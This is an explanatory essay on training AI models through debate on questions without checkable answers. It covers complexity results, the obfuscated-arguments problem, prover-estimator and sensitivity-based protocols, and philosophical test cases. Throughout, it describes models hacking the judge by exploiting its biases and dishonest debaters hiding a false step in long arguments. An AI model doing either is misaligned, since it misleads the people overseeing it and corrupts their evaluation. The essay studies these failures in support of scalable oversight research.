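# Debate between AI models as a training signal on questions without ground truth

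## What debate training is and which questions have no checkable answer

Debate training is a way to train AI models on questions whose answers the trainers cannot easily check. Two models argue about a question in front of a judge, whose verdict determines each model's reward. It is a form of reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model so that behavior that earned a high reward becomes more likely.

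*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed debate for tasks that the usual ways of teaching a model what people want don't cover. If a person can do a task, the model can copy the person. If a person cannot do the task but can recognise a good performance, such as a simulated robot doing a backflip, the model can learn from the person's ratings. But people cannot reliably rate outputs that are too hard to follow or contain a flaw too subtle to notice. Irving and colleagues hoped that a second model, rewarded for finding the flaw, would enable a judge to evaluate such outputs.

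### The debate game

"AI Safety via Debate" illustrates the method with the question of where to go on holiday. Two debaters, Alice and Bob, see the question and each commit to an answer. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. They then take turns making short statements. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. Bob replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. If Alice has nothing left to say that could change the judge's mind, she resigns and Bob wins.

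In the original game, each debater tries to maximise its chance of winning, and one side's gain is the other's loss. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) apply the same idea by giving Bob a reward of 1 − r when Alice receives r. Their judge is a language model that votes eight times on each debate, and r is the share of votes for Alice. If six of the eight votes in the holiday debate went to Bob, Alice would receive 0.25 and Bob 0.75.

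The full case for a destination is a tree of points and counterpoints far too large to show anyone, and the debate follows only one path through it. Nobody mentions Bali's beaches or the Alaskan summer, and a debater who suddenly switches to Hawaii loses. Irving and colleagues compare this with Go, where an amateur cannot evaluate two professionals' moves but can count the score at the end. One game between strong players is evidence about which of them had the better position. Irving and colleagues support the comparison with a result from complexity theory. But the proposal rests on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie in this game, and no theorem about ideal players can settle that. They acknowledge that whether the claim holds for a given judge and sort of question is an empirical matter, and where it fails, training rewards successful lies.

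Debate training uses the verdicts from many debates to change the model, making some ways of answering more likely than others. Irving and colleagues point out that the trained model can stop at its opening answer, so it just tells the holidaymaker "Bali". A debate can also be held when a question is asked, to help someone choose between two answers, and many experiments do only this. A judge's error in one such debate produces one bad answer, but the same error made throughout training teaches the models to repeat it, because doing so is rewarded. Evidence that debates help judges is therefore not enough to show that training on those judges' verdicts improves the models' answers.

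Usually one model plays both sides and improves by debating itself. This method, called self-play, earlier produced very strong programs for Go and chess. It is appealing because the opponent improves at the same rate as the player. In the 2018 proposal, two equal debaters may argue for any answer, including the same one, so that neither has to lie. Many experiments instead assign one debater the true answer and the other a false one. Kenton and colleagues use unequal roles, with a proposer who offers an answer and a critic who attacks it.

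### What counts as success

The judge is the person or model that reads the debate and gives the verdict, and is usually weaker or less informed than the debaters. Experimenters measure both judge accuracy and proposer accuracy, which are easy to confuse. Judge accuracy is how often the verdict matches the ground truth, meaning an answer that people accept as correct for reasons independent of the debate. Proposer accuracy is how often the proposer's own answers are correct, whatever the verdict.

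The average reward can rise while judge accuracy and proposer accuracy both fall, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose a proposer answers 100 questions and gets 60 right. The judge accepts 50 of the correct answers and 10 of the wrong ones, so 80 of its verdicts are correct and the average reward is 0.6. After some training, the proposer is more convincing but slightly less accurate. It gets 55 right, and the judge accepts all 55 plus 40 of the 45 wrong answers. The average reward has risen to 0.95, while judge accuracy has fallen from 80% to 60% and proposer accuracy from 60% to 55%.

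Judge hacking means winning verdicts by exploiting the judge's errors instead of by being right. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, apply the term to human judges too, whose prior beliefs and biases a capable model could learn to exploit. Both the proposer and the critic can hack the judge. Without ground truth, the trainer sees only the reward, so a rise from 0.6 to 0.95 looks like success even if it comes from judge hacking. Kenton and colleagues conclude that the trainer cannot identify when the model was at its best and stop there, so the method has to stay stable as training continues.

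Studies of debate often compare it with two other conditions, verifiable rewards and consultancy. With verifiable rewards, a program checks the model's answer against the known correct one, without a judge, which gives a rough upper limit for what debate could achieve. In consultancy, a single model argues unopposed for one answer, though the judge may ask questions. Carro and colleagues treat consultancy as a stand-in for ordinary training on human feedback, where people rate an output without hearing a case against it.

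What the judge is asked to decide also matters. In the mathematical tasks of Kenton and colleagues, the judge decides whether the proposer's final answer is correct and does not grade the reasoning. Irving and colleagues suggested a looser instruction, to pick the debater who said "the most useful true thing". The looser instruction is probably the only one available for philosophical questions, because they seldom have a final answer that anyone could grade separately from the argument for it.

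### Four kinds of question without a check

"No checkable answer" covers several situations, and debate has quite different prospects in each.

Some questions have an answer that takes too much work to check. For example, to count the primes with at most a thousand binary digits, testing any one number is easy, but there are about 10^301 numbers to test. Irving and colleagues also imagine a proof thousands of pages long in a branch of mathematics the judge has never studied. One debater names the line with the first mistake, the other defends that line, and the judge only has to check one small inference. Debate was designed for this situation, where the proof is either valid or not but the judge can't check all of it.

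On other questions, such as whether human activity is the main cause of recent global warming, experts know the answer but much of the public disputes it. The obstacle here is what the judge already believes. Irving and colleagues worried about belief bias, the habit of rating an argument by whether one likes its conclusion, and asked whether any reply could change the mind of a judge who believed a falsehood before the debate began. Experimenters can at least test this by scoring judges' verdicts against the experts' answers.

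People dispute whether many moral questions have a correct answer. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, gives the example of whether it is morally acceptable to use pigs in medical experiments. Answers differ between value systems, and Carlsmith adds that they may also differ within a single value system, depending on how someone extends its concepts to the new case. He thinks people may still care a great deal about which extension a model uses, even if none is objectively right, because one of them is in some sense their own.

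Finally, a question can be ill-posed. Carlsmith suggests there may be no answer to whether a self-replicating cellular automaton (a pattern on a grid that copies itself by fixed rules) is alive, because the word "alive" came into use to describe plants and animals and nothing in its use settles this case. More argument will not help, and the right response is to say that the question is ill-posed or to ask a better one.

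Philosophers would disagree about how to sort these questions. A moral realist, who holds that moral questions have correct answers whatever anyone thinks, would group the question about pigs with the one about prime numbers, because both have an answer that we lack the means to check. Someone who thinks moral language states no facts would put it closer to the question about the automaton. A trainer who gives a model a thousand philosophical questions will often not know which kind each one is.

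In the debate game, Irving and colleagues want the judge to reward a debater who admits ignorance and successfully argues that it is justified. In the holiday debate, Alice could claim that Alaska and Bali are too dissimilar to rank. To beat her, Bob would have to name an advantage of Bali that nothing about Alaska offsets. Irving and colleagues also recognize that the method would be useless if "nobody can know" always won, and philosophy supplies excellent arguments that nobody can know things. Trainers would notice a model that constantly pleaded ignorance, but they might miss one that doesn't plead ignorance when it should, as long as its opponent fails to convince the judge that ignorance is justified.

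Experiments have mostly used questions with known answers, because judge accuracy is undefined without a ground truth. Kenton and colleagues use mathematics problems and keep the correct answers out of debate training, using them only for measurement. They name "subjective value judgments" among the tasks that need a method like debate, because one would simply train on correct answers where they exist. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, test code and logic and warn that, without further validation, their result is not evidence of transfer to fuzzier domains. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) is an exception that tests subjective questions, where neither the judge nor the debaters have a ground truth to appeal to. It recommends that anyone who wants to train with debate test it on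 moral questions too.

### Why anyone wants a reward for philosophical reasoning

The most developed case comes from people who want AI models to take over part of alignment research, the work of making AI systems behave as intended. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Carlsmith sorts fields by how people evaluate the work done in them. In some fields, they check whether a metric has improved. In what he calls normal science, they test claims with experiments and formal proofs. In conceptual research, they have none of these checks, so they think about a claim, argue about it and come to a view that no later result will correct. His central examples include philosophy and futurism, where forecasts can eventually be checked, but not before somebody has to act on them. The category depends on which checks are available, not on the kind of thinking involved, so Carlsmith excludes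 relativity, a conceptual breakthrough that could be tested by observation and mathematics.

Evaluation matters here because a developer can train directly on an evaluator's verdicts, and because without a way to tell good work from bad, the developer cannot know whether any other change helped. Carlsmith thinks humans have a weak record of evaluating conceptual work. Physicists tend to converge, while disagreement among philosophers is widespread and persistent. Yet part of alignment research is conceptual in his sense, including attempts to say what an agent is and overall arguments that a system is safe to deploy. A model trained to please evaluators of such work may learn to appeal to their biases.

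He concedes that analytic philosophers often agree about what counts as a novel argument or a forceful objection, even when they agree on none of the big conclusions. Someone designing a judge could score it against that agreement on narrow questions. The remaining disagreement still makes him pessimistic. He also doubts that a large team of untrained online workers could evaluate new work in string theory, even after listening to AI models debate it.

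Carlsmith's essay on human-like philosophy gives a further reason, which concerns models in ordinary use. A model that is supposed to avoid manipulating people has to do philosophy to decide what counts as manipulation in situations nobody has met before. Asking the user may not help, because if the user would say yes to one description of the situation and no to another, the model still has to decide whether its choice of description is manipulative. Carlsmith expects advanced models to become capable of this kind of reasoning more or less by default, and worries more about whether they will be disposed to use it. He adds that a model doesn't need subtle philosophy to see that it should not lie about its motives or kill people.

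*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK government's AI Security Institute, separates crisp tasks, where success is verifiable and experts agree, from fuzzy tasks, which lack clear criteria. Some fuzzy tasks are still easy to supervise. For example, anyone can say whether a photograph contains a bus, even though nobody can fully specify what a bus looks like. The problem is with "hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks", where human judgement is also systematically flawed. To show that experts can have flawed judgement too, the paper cites the aether, the medium for light waves that nineteenth-century physicists widely accepted on little evidence. Experiments eventually corrected the physicists, but Bowkis and colleagues argue that alignment researchers may not get that chance, because an overly optimistic safety assessment could lead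 to the release of a dangerous system before anyone finds the mistake.

They argue that human approval does not indicate correctness on such tasks, and that training on approval makes the problem worse because the errors that remain will be the ones reviewers are least likely to catch. They see two alternatives: training on easier tasks and hoping the skill carries over, or using scalable oversight, which covers methods, including debate, that help a weaker supervisor evaluate a stronger model.

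They are not confident that debate will work, even though one of them, Geoffrey Irving, was the first author of the 2018 proposal. Debate breaks a large claim into smaller ones until the judge can decide. But some of the smaller claims may still be matters of judgement on which experts differ, such as how relevant a certain experiment is to the behaviour of a different model. Breaking up the claim helps only if the pieces are easier to judge than the whole, and they say how far this holds is an open question. Separate pieces of evidence also have to be combined. Ten independent studies that each doubled the odds that a system is safe would together multiply the odds by 1,024, but ten that all repeated the same evidence would only double them. A debate that follows a single line of deductive argument gives the judge no good way to tell these cases apart. Irving and colleagues had already listed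 weighing separate lines of evidence among their reasons to worry.

Bowkis and colleagues suggest testing these methods on questions whose answers are known. Experimenters could use tasks that a specialist can mark but a layperson cannot, and see whether a method improves the layperson's judgement. They could also use research problems solved after a model's training data ends, so that the answer is known but the model has not seen it.

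## Mathematical results and the obfuscated-arguments problem

Irving and colleagues backed their proposal with a theorem about how much a weak judge can learn from two far stronger debaters. The theorem belongs to complexity theory, which sorts problems by the time or memory needed to solve them. It assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power, and debates between people soon showed how much the result depends on that assumption. Later protocols recover part of the result for more realistic debaters, but mainly for arguments that still hold when some of their premises are wrong.

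### What perfect debaters could settle

In the theorem, a computer program that runs in polynomial time stands in for the human judge. Polynomial time means that the number of steps the program takes grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length, such as its square.

If a single debater gives the judge an answer and a proof, the judge can settle any question in the class NP, which contains the questions where a "yes" has a short proof that a fast program can check. For example, whether a very large sudoku has a solution is in NP, because a completed grid is easy to check even if it was hard to find. Irving and colleagues compare this one-debater setup with ordinary reinforcement learning on human ratings.

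PSPACE is the class of questions that a program can answer with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. One example is whether the first player can force a win in Go when the number of turns is limited. A program can play through every possible game one at a time, reusing the same memory, though it would need far longer than the age of the universe. A "yes" seems to have no short proof, because a winning strategy must include a reply to everything the opponent might do. PSPACE includes all of NP, and computer scientists believe it is much larger, but nobody has proved this.

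According to the 2018 theorem, every problem in PSPACE has a polynomial-time judge for which optimal play in a debate of polynomially many steps gives the right answer. The proof takes only a few lines because a debate is a two-player game. Alice wins if she can make a statement such that, whatever Bob replies, she can make another, and so on until the judge agrees with her. Complexity theorists already knew that questions of this alternating form make up PSPACE.

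Counting primes shows how the recursion works. There are six primes below 16 (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13), but suppose Alice says there are seven. She has to split her total between the two halves of the range, and claims four primes below 8 and three from 8 to 15. The first count is right, so Bob challenges the second. Alice splits that range too, claiming two primes from 8 to 11 and one from 12 to 15. Bob challenges the range from 8 to 11. She claims one prime in the pair 8 and 9 and one in the pair 10 and 11, and he challenges 8 and 9. Alice now has to name the prime in that pair. She says 9, and the judge notices that 9 is 3 times 3.

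Alice's numbers have to add up at every stage, so if her total is false, her claim about at least one of the halves must also be false. The judge only does addition and tests one number at the end. The same debate over all the numbers with up to a thousand binary digits would take about a thousand rounds.

The theorem assumes that Bob knows which half contains the lie. For very large numbers, he would have to count more primes than any computer could. It also assumes that the judge is right about the final claim, which is safe when the claim is about whether 9 is prime but not when it is a disputed moral intuition. Less obviously, it assumes that the designer can choose a judge to suit the problem, whereas human judges come with whatever abilities and errors they have. Irving and colleagues call these results analogies and do not expect any practical training method to reach all of PSPACE.

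### Debates between people

*Writeup* describes how Barnes, Christiano and colleagues tested debate at OpenAI in the second half of 2019, with people as debaters and judges. They reasoned that if you pay a physicist by how good her answers look to a layperson, you will get lazy and wrong answers. If no set of rules could fix that for human experts, it would probably be hard to fix for superhuman models too.

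Barnes and colleagues took their questions from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short but tricky problems. One asks what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble in it melts. One debater honestly defended the right answer, and the other defended a worse answer by any means available. They aimed for judges to pick the right answer more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes. They wanted questions with one answer that was clearly right to anyone who understood the problem, which would have ruled out most philosophical questions. Several of the physics questions caused trouble when a reasonable case for another answer turned up.

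Free-form debates did not work reliably, even with very smart and motivated judges who spent about an hour on them. The dishonest debater could ignore a question, pretend not to understand it, or steer the conversation away from the weak part of the argument. So the team made the debaters choose one claim in each round and argue only about that claim in the next. But short statements about unfamiliar concepts are ambiguous, so the dishonest debater could still claim later to have meant whatever was convenient.

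Their remedy was cross-examination, in which a debater questions a copy of the opponent from an earlier point in the debate. The copy does not know which part of the argument was attacked later, so it cannot adjust its meaning to fit the attack. A trainer can save such copies of a model but not of a person, so for human debaters the team proposed approximations, such as a teammate who has read only the earlier part of the debate. In theory, cross-examination takes debate beyond PSPACE to NEXP, which includes questions whose proofs are exponentially long, and it also seemed to help in practice.

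The next problem, which Barnes and Christiano named the obfuscated-arguments problem in *Debate update* (2020), had no such remedy. A dishonest debater could build a long argument with a fatal error somewhere in it. The honest debater knew the conclusion was false but could not find the error, and the dishonest debater did not know where it was either.

Prime numbers again give the simplest illustration. RSA-2048 is a 2,048-bit number that is the product of two large primes. A quick test shows that it is not prime but does not reveal the factors, which nobody knows how to find in a reasonable time. Suppose Alice insists that the number is prime. She picks a value X and claims that the number has no factor below X and no factor above X. Bob knows that one of these claims is false, but if he could reliably tell which, he could factor the number. Barnes and Christiano doubt that this particular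 case would defeat a debate, because Bob could explain to the judge why failing to find a factor is not evidence that none exists. They are more worried by arguments that look like ordinary honest ones.

A debater can construct an obfuscated argument as follows. Suppose Alice wants to defend a false claim F. She picks a statement A that is about 50% likely to be true and that neither she nor her opponent, Bob, can settle. She then claims "A is true" and "if A is true, then F is true". If A is true, the second claim is false, because F is false. If A is false, the first claim is false and the second is true. Exactly one of her two claims is therefore false, and Bob cannot tell which. She can defend each of them with two more claims built in the same way, and exactly one of the resulting four will be false. After seven rounds there are 128 claims, of which 127 are true.

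As far as Barnes and Christiano could tell, a debater could use an obfuscated argument on any of the physics questions they were studying. Their evidence comes from a small group working on a few problems, and they give no figure for how often such arguments fooled judges. But it does show that obfuscation also arises outside cryptography.

### A hundred subclaims and one mistake

Suppose Alice defends a false answer with 100 subclaims. Her conclusion follows only if all of them are true, and exactly one is false. Bob is sure that the conclusion is false but doesn't know which subclaim is wrong, so he picks one at random, and a judge who never makes mistakes checks it. Bob finds the flaw 1% of the time. In the other 99% of debates, the judge sees Alice defend a true subclaim, so training rewards her for arguing for a false answer.

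An honest Alice with 100 true subclaims would win every debate, so lying loses her only one in a hundred. Even a fairly good judge's errors can hide a difference that small. If the judge errs on 5% of final claims, the honest Alice wins 95% of the time and the dishonest one 94.1%. If each subclaim rested on 100 smaller ones, Bob's chance of finding the flaw would fall to 1 in 10,000.

Telling the judge to distrust long arguments doesn't solve this. If Bob could win just by saying there must be a mistake somewhere, he could also defeat Alice when she is honest. Whether or not she is honest, the judge sees a complicated argument, one debater who defends it and another who says it probably contains an error, and any step the judge checks will almost certainly be correct.

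Barnes and Christiano looked for another feature that would distinguish dishonest arguments from honest ones. Obfuscated arguments are long and can fail because of one false step, but honest arguments about the same physics problems often had both properties too. When they had expanded less than half of each of two honest arguments, each already contained around 30 claims. To reach the right verdict, the judge often had to be at least 99% sure of a claim, which they thought was probably unreasonable to expect. An expert's real reason for a belief may also be intuition built up from many earlier problems, which she may be unable to break down into steps a layperson could follow.

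They concluded that debate can only be used to verify an argument if checking random steps would reveal a flaw if the argument were wrong, because the argument is short or because it takes many flaws to overturn it. Debaters limited to polynomial time can only establish conclusions in the complexity class MA, which is roughly NP with a judge who can flip coins. Debate therefore loses most of its advantage over a single debater with a written proof.

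### Writing out every step

In 2023, Jonah Brown-Cohen, Geoffrey Irving and Georgios Piliouras proposed doubly-efficient debate as a way round the problem. Alice writes out every step of her argument instead of the debate narrowing to one part of it. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, a 2024 post about the work, uses the example of a review of the evidence on whether caffeine helps students learn. The instructions might be to search for studies, discard those with clear methodological flaws, keep only randomised trials that lasted at least six weeks, and run a certain statistical analysis. Deciding whether a flaw is "clear" takes human judgement, so a person checking the whole review could have to make thousands of decisions.

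In the debate, Alice carries out the instructions and writes a full transcript, including her prediction of what a human would say at each point that calls for judgement. Bob reads the transcript and points to one step that he thinks is wrong. The judge checks only that step. Alice wins if the step is correct, and Bob wins if it isn't.

The protocol is called "doubly-efficient" because the number of human judgements needed stays constant however long the task is, and the honest debater needs only slightly more computation than the task itself, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. Another version handles human judgements that vary from one occasion to the next. In that version, Alice predicts a probability for each judgement, and Bob can challenge her prediction.

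Obfuscation fails here because every step is small enough for a human to judge and, by assumption, Bob can predict those judgements. He can go through the transcript line by line until he finds the mistake. To claim that RSA-2048 is prime, Alice would have to rule out possible factors one at a time, and she would never finish.

The drawback is the length of the transcript. A model may have learned shortcuts to an answer, and laying out the argument in steps that a human could judge might take as much text as the model was trained on. Alice could instead write a short transcript in steps that only a model can judge, and expand a step into human terms only when Bob challenges it. If there were 1,000 such steps, each expanding into 1,000 human ones, and Bob challenged one, she would write 2,000 lines instead of a million. But Bob may not know which of the short steps is false, in which case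 he would again have to guess which one to challenge.

### Prover-estimator debate

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) presents a protocol, first released in 2025, that keeps the zooming in but changes Bob's task. Alice, the prover, still breaks a claim into subclaims. Bob, the estimator, only has to say how probable each subclaim is, rather than find the false one, and Alice has to show that he is wrong.

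The debate starts with Alice's answer, yes or no, and Bob's probability that the answer is yes. Alice earns a small reward in proportion to the probability that Bob gives her answer. Each round then goes as follows:

1. Alice says whether Bob's probability for the current claim is too high, too low or about right, and breaks the claim into subclaims.
2. Bob gives a joint probability distribution over the subclaims. It covers how likely each is to be true and also how they go together, so he can express "one of these is false, but I don't know which".
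3. The protocol draws a set of true and false answers at random from Bob's distribution and works out whether the current claim would be true on those answers. Alice gains if Bob's earlier probability was off in the direction she named, and loses if it was off in the other direction.
4. Alice picks one subclaim, which becomes the claim for the next round.

In the last round, a human judges the remaining claim, and the protocol compares Bob's probability with that judgment. Bob's reward is always the negative of Alice's.

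This removes Alice's advantage in the example with 100 subclaims. Bob says at the start that her conclusion has a 0% chance of being true, so she earns nothing for her answer. He gives each subclaim a 99% chance and adds that exactly one is false. Every draw from his distribution then makes the conclusion false, which matches his 0%, so Alice earns nothing from the consistency check. If she instead picks a subclaim and says that 99% is too low, and the human checks it, she gains 0.01 ninety-nine times out of a hundred and loses 0.99 once, so her average reward is zero.

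But Bob could use the same numbers against an honest Alice whose 100 subclaims are all true. She would gain 0.01 when the human checked her subclaim, and nothing before that. Whether this is enough to deter him depends on how much he would have lost by honestly agreeing with her at the start, which the stability condition addresses.

Suppose each subclaim in an argument has a true answer, but random errors make each answer wrong with probability at most ε. The argument is ρ-stable if, for every ε and every such pattern of random errors, its conclusion is wrong with probability at most ρ × ε. When ρ is low, a small chance of error in each subclaim can cause only a small chance of error in the conclusion. If the conclusion requires all 100 subclaims to be true, ρ is 100, so a 1% chance of error in each can make the conclusion certain to be wrong.

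Brown-Cohen and colleagues contrast this with a claim that most studies support a certain drug. If 60 out of 90 studies do, an opponent has to discredit 15 of those 60 to remove the majority. To be certain of overturning the conclusion, he must therefore assign at least a 25% chance of error to an average supporting study, which makes ρ equal to 4.

The protocol scales its rewards to the value of ρ that the designer chooses. With ρ set to 4 and a single round of subclaims, Bob loses 1/16 (0.0625) to Alice if he honestly agrees with her. If he denies the true claim about the drug, he has to put at least 25% doubt on some study that does support it. Alice picks that study and gains at least 0.25 from him, so he loses at least four times as much by lying as by being honest. Against the true argument with 100 necessary subclaims, he loses only 0.01 by lying, less than by being honest, so he lies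 successfully.

In longer debates, the stakes grow by a factor of ρ each round. Without this growth, Bob could drift gradually from a lie towards the truth and lose a little each round. The growth means that he loses more in the round when he finally becomes honest than he gained in all the earlier ones.

The main theorem has two halves. If Alice can answer every subclaim correctly and her argument is ρ-stable, she can earn an average reward of at least 1/ρ^(d+1), where d is the number of rounds, however powerful Bob is. The theorem allows these conditions to fail on a small share of questions. The second half limits what a dishonest Alice can earn. For any strategy she adopts, some Bob with not much more computing power than hers can hold her average reward to p/ρ^(d+1) + η, where p is the share of questions she answers correctly and η is a margin that the designer chooses. This half does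 not require stability. If Alice's argument is unstable, the protocol tends to reject it, even if it is sound.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues use this to derive a result about training in which Alice settles on a strategy first and Bob then finds his best response. If the conditions hold for nearly all questions and Alice does close to the best she can under this arrangement, she answers nearly all of them correctly. They recommend updating Bob several times for each update to Alice, so that she always faces an opponent who has adapted to her.

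They add that the trainer can tell from Alice's average reward whether training has worked, because that reward falls below a known threshold if she cannot make stable arguments that she knows to be true. This test would be very useful on questions without ground truth, where judge hacking can also produce a high reward. But it works only if the human's final decisions are right and Bob has found a nearly optimal response, and the trainer has no obvious way to confirm either.

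Another limitation is the size of Bob, which grows exponentially with the number of subclaims per round, by a factor of 2^(3q) for q subclaims. This factor is about 33,000 for five subclaims and about 10^90 for 100, so Alice can only split a claim into a few parts at a time. Bob's size also grows with the inverse square of η, which must be smaller than the reward for honesty for the trainer to notice the difference. With ρ at 4 and five rounds, that reward is 1/4,096, so the inverse square of η is at least about 17 million.

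The proof also shows only that a suitable Bob exists. It constructs him by starting with uninformative guesses, finding a way Alice could tell those guesses from the truth, correcting for it, and repeating. Each correction uses the true answers, so the procedure can't be carried out on a question that nobody can answer. A trainer would have to hope that ordinary training finds a Bob who is about as good.

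The main theorem in an earlier preprint was wrong because of how it defined stability, and three of the authors found and fixed the error. The corrected definition limits errors in each subclaim's marginal probability, meaning the probability of that subclaim taken by itself.

### Picking subclaims at random

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) simplifies the game. Alice breaks her claim into subclaims and says which are true. Bob then either shows that her argument is too sensitive to small errors, in which case she loses at once, or picks a subclaim for the next round. He picks at random, with a higher probability for subclaims that the conclusion depends on more. After d rounds, a human judges the last subclaim.

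Suppose Alice says that two thirds of the papers in a field support her claim, when at most half do. At least a quarter of the papers she lists must then be wrong or irrelevant, so Bob has at least a one in four chance of finding a bad one by picking at random, even if he can't tell good papers from bad. If Alice instead says that 50 out of 99 papers support her, a single bad paper would overturn the majority, and Bob might have to check all 50 to find it. He can object that this argument is too sensitive to a single error. Here he only has to understand how the argument is structured, whereas the 2018 theorem required him to know where the lie was.

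Li and colleagues prove that an honest Alice always wins if she can find an argument with sensitivity at most ρ in every round and can answer all the subclaims. If her original answer is wrong, she loses with probability at least 1/ρ^d, whatever she does. These guarantees hold for each question, while those of prover-estimator debate hold on average over many questions. Honesty is also the best strategy for each debater regardless of what the other does, which Li and colleagues expect to make training more stable.

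With ρ at 4 and five rounds, a dishonest Alice might lose only one debate in 1,024, so the trainer has to run several thousand debates on the same question to be confident of catching her. That is still far less work than checking every final claim, since 99 subclaims in each round would produce about 9.5 billion of them. But the theorem assumes the human is never wrong. If the human erred on 1% of final claims, an honest Alice would lose about ten debates in every 1,024, and her record could look worse than a dishonest Alice's.

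Li and colleagues also prove that no method of this kind can do much better. If the sensitivity is at least ρ in every round and the final claims are all different, any procedure that is right 90% of the time needs at least 0.8 × ρ^d human judgements, or about 820 in this example. Their protocol is "instance-optimal" in the sense that this limit applies to each particular question, not just the hardest ones. The proof treats the human as a black box that answers questions without revealing how it reaches them. In other areas of complexity theory, researchers have avoided such limits by examining how the box works, but Li and colleagues find it implausible that this could be done for human judgement.

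### Are philosophical arguments stable?

These papers illustrate stability with scientific literature and legal evidence but do not apply it to philosophy. The following application is an inference from their definitions, not one of their results.

The sorites paradox is a natural test. If a thousand grains of sand make a heap, and taking one grain away from a heap always leaves a heap, then a single grain is a heap. The full argument has 1,000 premises: the claim about a thousand grains and 999 steps such as "if 412 grains make a heap, so do 411". All of them have to be true, so ρ is 1,000. A 0.1% doubt about each premise can add up to certainty that one of them is false.

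This has the same structure as the argument with 100 subclaims, and prover-estimator debate with a low ρ would handle it well. Bob would assign each premise a probability of 99.9% and the conclusion a probability of zero, and Alice could not gain by picking a premise unless she knew better than Bob where the heap ends. This seems like the right outcome, because almost everyone rejects the conclusion but cannot name the false premise.

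Splitting the argument into stages doesn't remove the sensitivity. If Alice halves the chain of premises in each round, each split has a ρ of only 2 and would pass Bob's check in the protocol of Li and colleagues. But reaching a single premise takes ten rounds, and the factors of 2 multiply to 1,024. The trainer would need thousands of debates to have a good chance of finding one false premise.

It is not clear that any number of debates would be enough. Each debate ends with a question like whether 411 grains make a heap if 412 do, and most judges would say yes every time. They accept all the premises and the logic but still reject the conclusion that a single grain is a heap. The theorems don't cover such judges, because they assume that correct answers to the final claims imply the correct answer to the original question. If the designer allowed enough sensitivity for the whole chain,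 Alice would win every debate and the model would learn that conclusion.

Most philosophical arguments are much shorter than this. For example, a simple argument against using pigs in a medical experiment has three necessary premises: the pigs would suffer severely, it is wrong to cause severe suffering except to prevent something worse, and the experiment would not prevent anything worse. Its ρ is therefore 3, which makes it more stable than the claim about the drug. So the condition does not rule out philosophical arguments in general.

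The guarantee is weak in such a case, though. The error in the conclusion is at most three times the error in the premises, so if a judge's probability for each premise could easily be wrong by 20 percentage points, the conclusion could be wrong by 60. If the judge thinks the three premises are independent and each 80% likely, the conclusion is 51% likely. At 79% each, it is 49% likely, and nobody can defend the difference between 79% and 80% on a question about when suffering is justified. A low ρ helps when people can judge the individual premises accurately, which is often impossible in philosophy.

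An argument can also be stable because all of its sensitivity is inside one premise. For example, a policy might spare a million shrimps some pain, if they can feel pain, but do harm to people that is as bad as the pain of a thousand shrimps. On a simple calculation, the policy is worthwhile if the chance that shrimps feel pain is above 0.1%. "The chance is above 0.1%" is then the only disputed premise, so ρ is 1 and the debate reaches it immediately. But the judge cannot tell a chance of 0.2%, which would justify the policy, from one of 0.05%, which would not.

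Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that future protocols might use a proof checker such as Lean for claims that depend on every step being right, and debate for claims that rest on a lot of imperfect evidence. Philosophical arguments often combine the difficulties of both, since they have the strict structure of a proof and premises as uncertain as that evidence. Lean could confirm that the conclusion about the pigs follows from the premises, but hardly anyone disputes that step.

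Philosophers do sometimes argue by combining several considerations, none of which is decisive. If six of nine considerations hold and a majority is enough, ρ is 3 and Alice's argument can survive the loss of one. This is the closest philosophy comes to the studies of the drug. However, the protocols require a rule for getting from the subclaims to the conclusion, agreed before the debate starts. Counting studies is at least a plausible rule for a drug. In ethics, a utilitarian would weigh all the considerations together, while someone who believes that rights always outweigh welfare would treat a single one as decisive. Alice and Bob could debate which rule to use, but that is also a philosophical question, and they would need an agreed rule to settle it.

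## Debates that end in contested intuitions

The theorems about debate assume that the judge is right about the final claim. When the question is philosophical, that claim is often an intuition about a hypothetical case, and experts' intuitions about it differ. This happens, for example, in population ethics, which compares outcomes with different numbers of people.

### The Repugnant Conclusion as a debate

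The "Repugnant Conclusion" is the philosopher Derek Parfit's name for the claim that, however many very happy people there are, a large enough population of people whose lives are barely worth living would be better. Parfit spent decades looking for a way to avoid it, but other philosophers, including Torbjörn Tännsjö and Michael Huemer, accept it.

To turn this into a debate, we can give each life a number for how good it is for the person living it, where a number above zero means the life is worth living. World A has 1,000 people at 90, and world Z has 100,000 people at 2. Alice says that Z is better than A, and Bob denies it.

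Alice's argument uses a third world, A+, which contains the 1,000 people from A, now at 91, and another 99,000 people at 1. She has three premises:

1. Addition: A+ is better than A, because everyone in A is better off and the extra people have lives worth living.
2. Levelling: Z is better than A+, because it has the same number of people, a higher total (200,000 against 190,000) and no inequality.
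3. Transitivity: if Z is better than A+ and A+ is better than A, then Z is better than A.

Bob has to challenge Addition, Levelling or transitivity. Anyone who cares about total welfare or equality will find Levelling hard to attack. Most people think transitivity is part of what "better" means, although the philosopher Larry Temkin has argued against it. So Bob picks Addition, and the debate reaches its final claim in one step. Both debaters and the judge can see exactly where the disagreement is, so nothing is obfuscated.

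Alice says that nobody in A would have any reason to object to A+, and that the new people are glad to be alive. Bob says that surrounding a thousand flourishing people with 99,000 who barely have a reason to live is no improvement. If Alice asks him to prove it, he can reverse her argument and say that Z is clearly not better than A, Levelling and Transitivity are true, and therefore Addition is false. His argument is as valid as hers. They agree that Addition, Levelling, Transitivity and "Z is not better than A" cannot all be true, but disagree about which one to give up.

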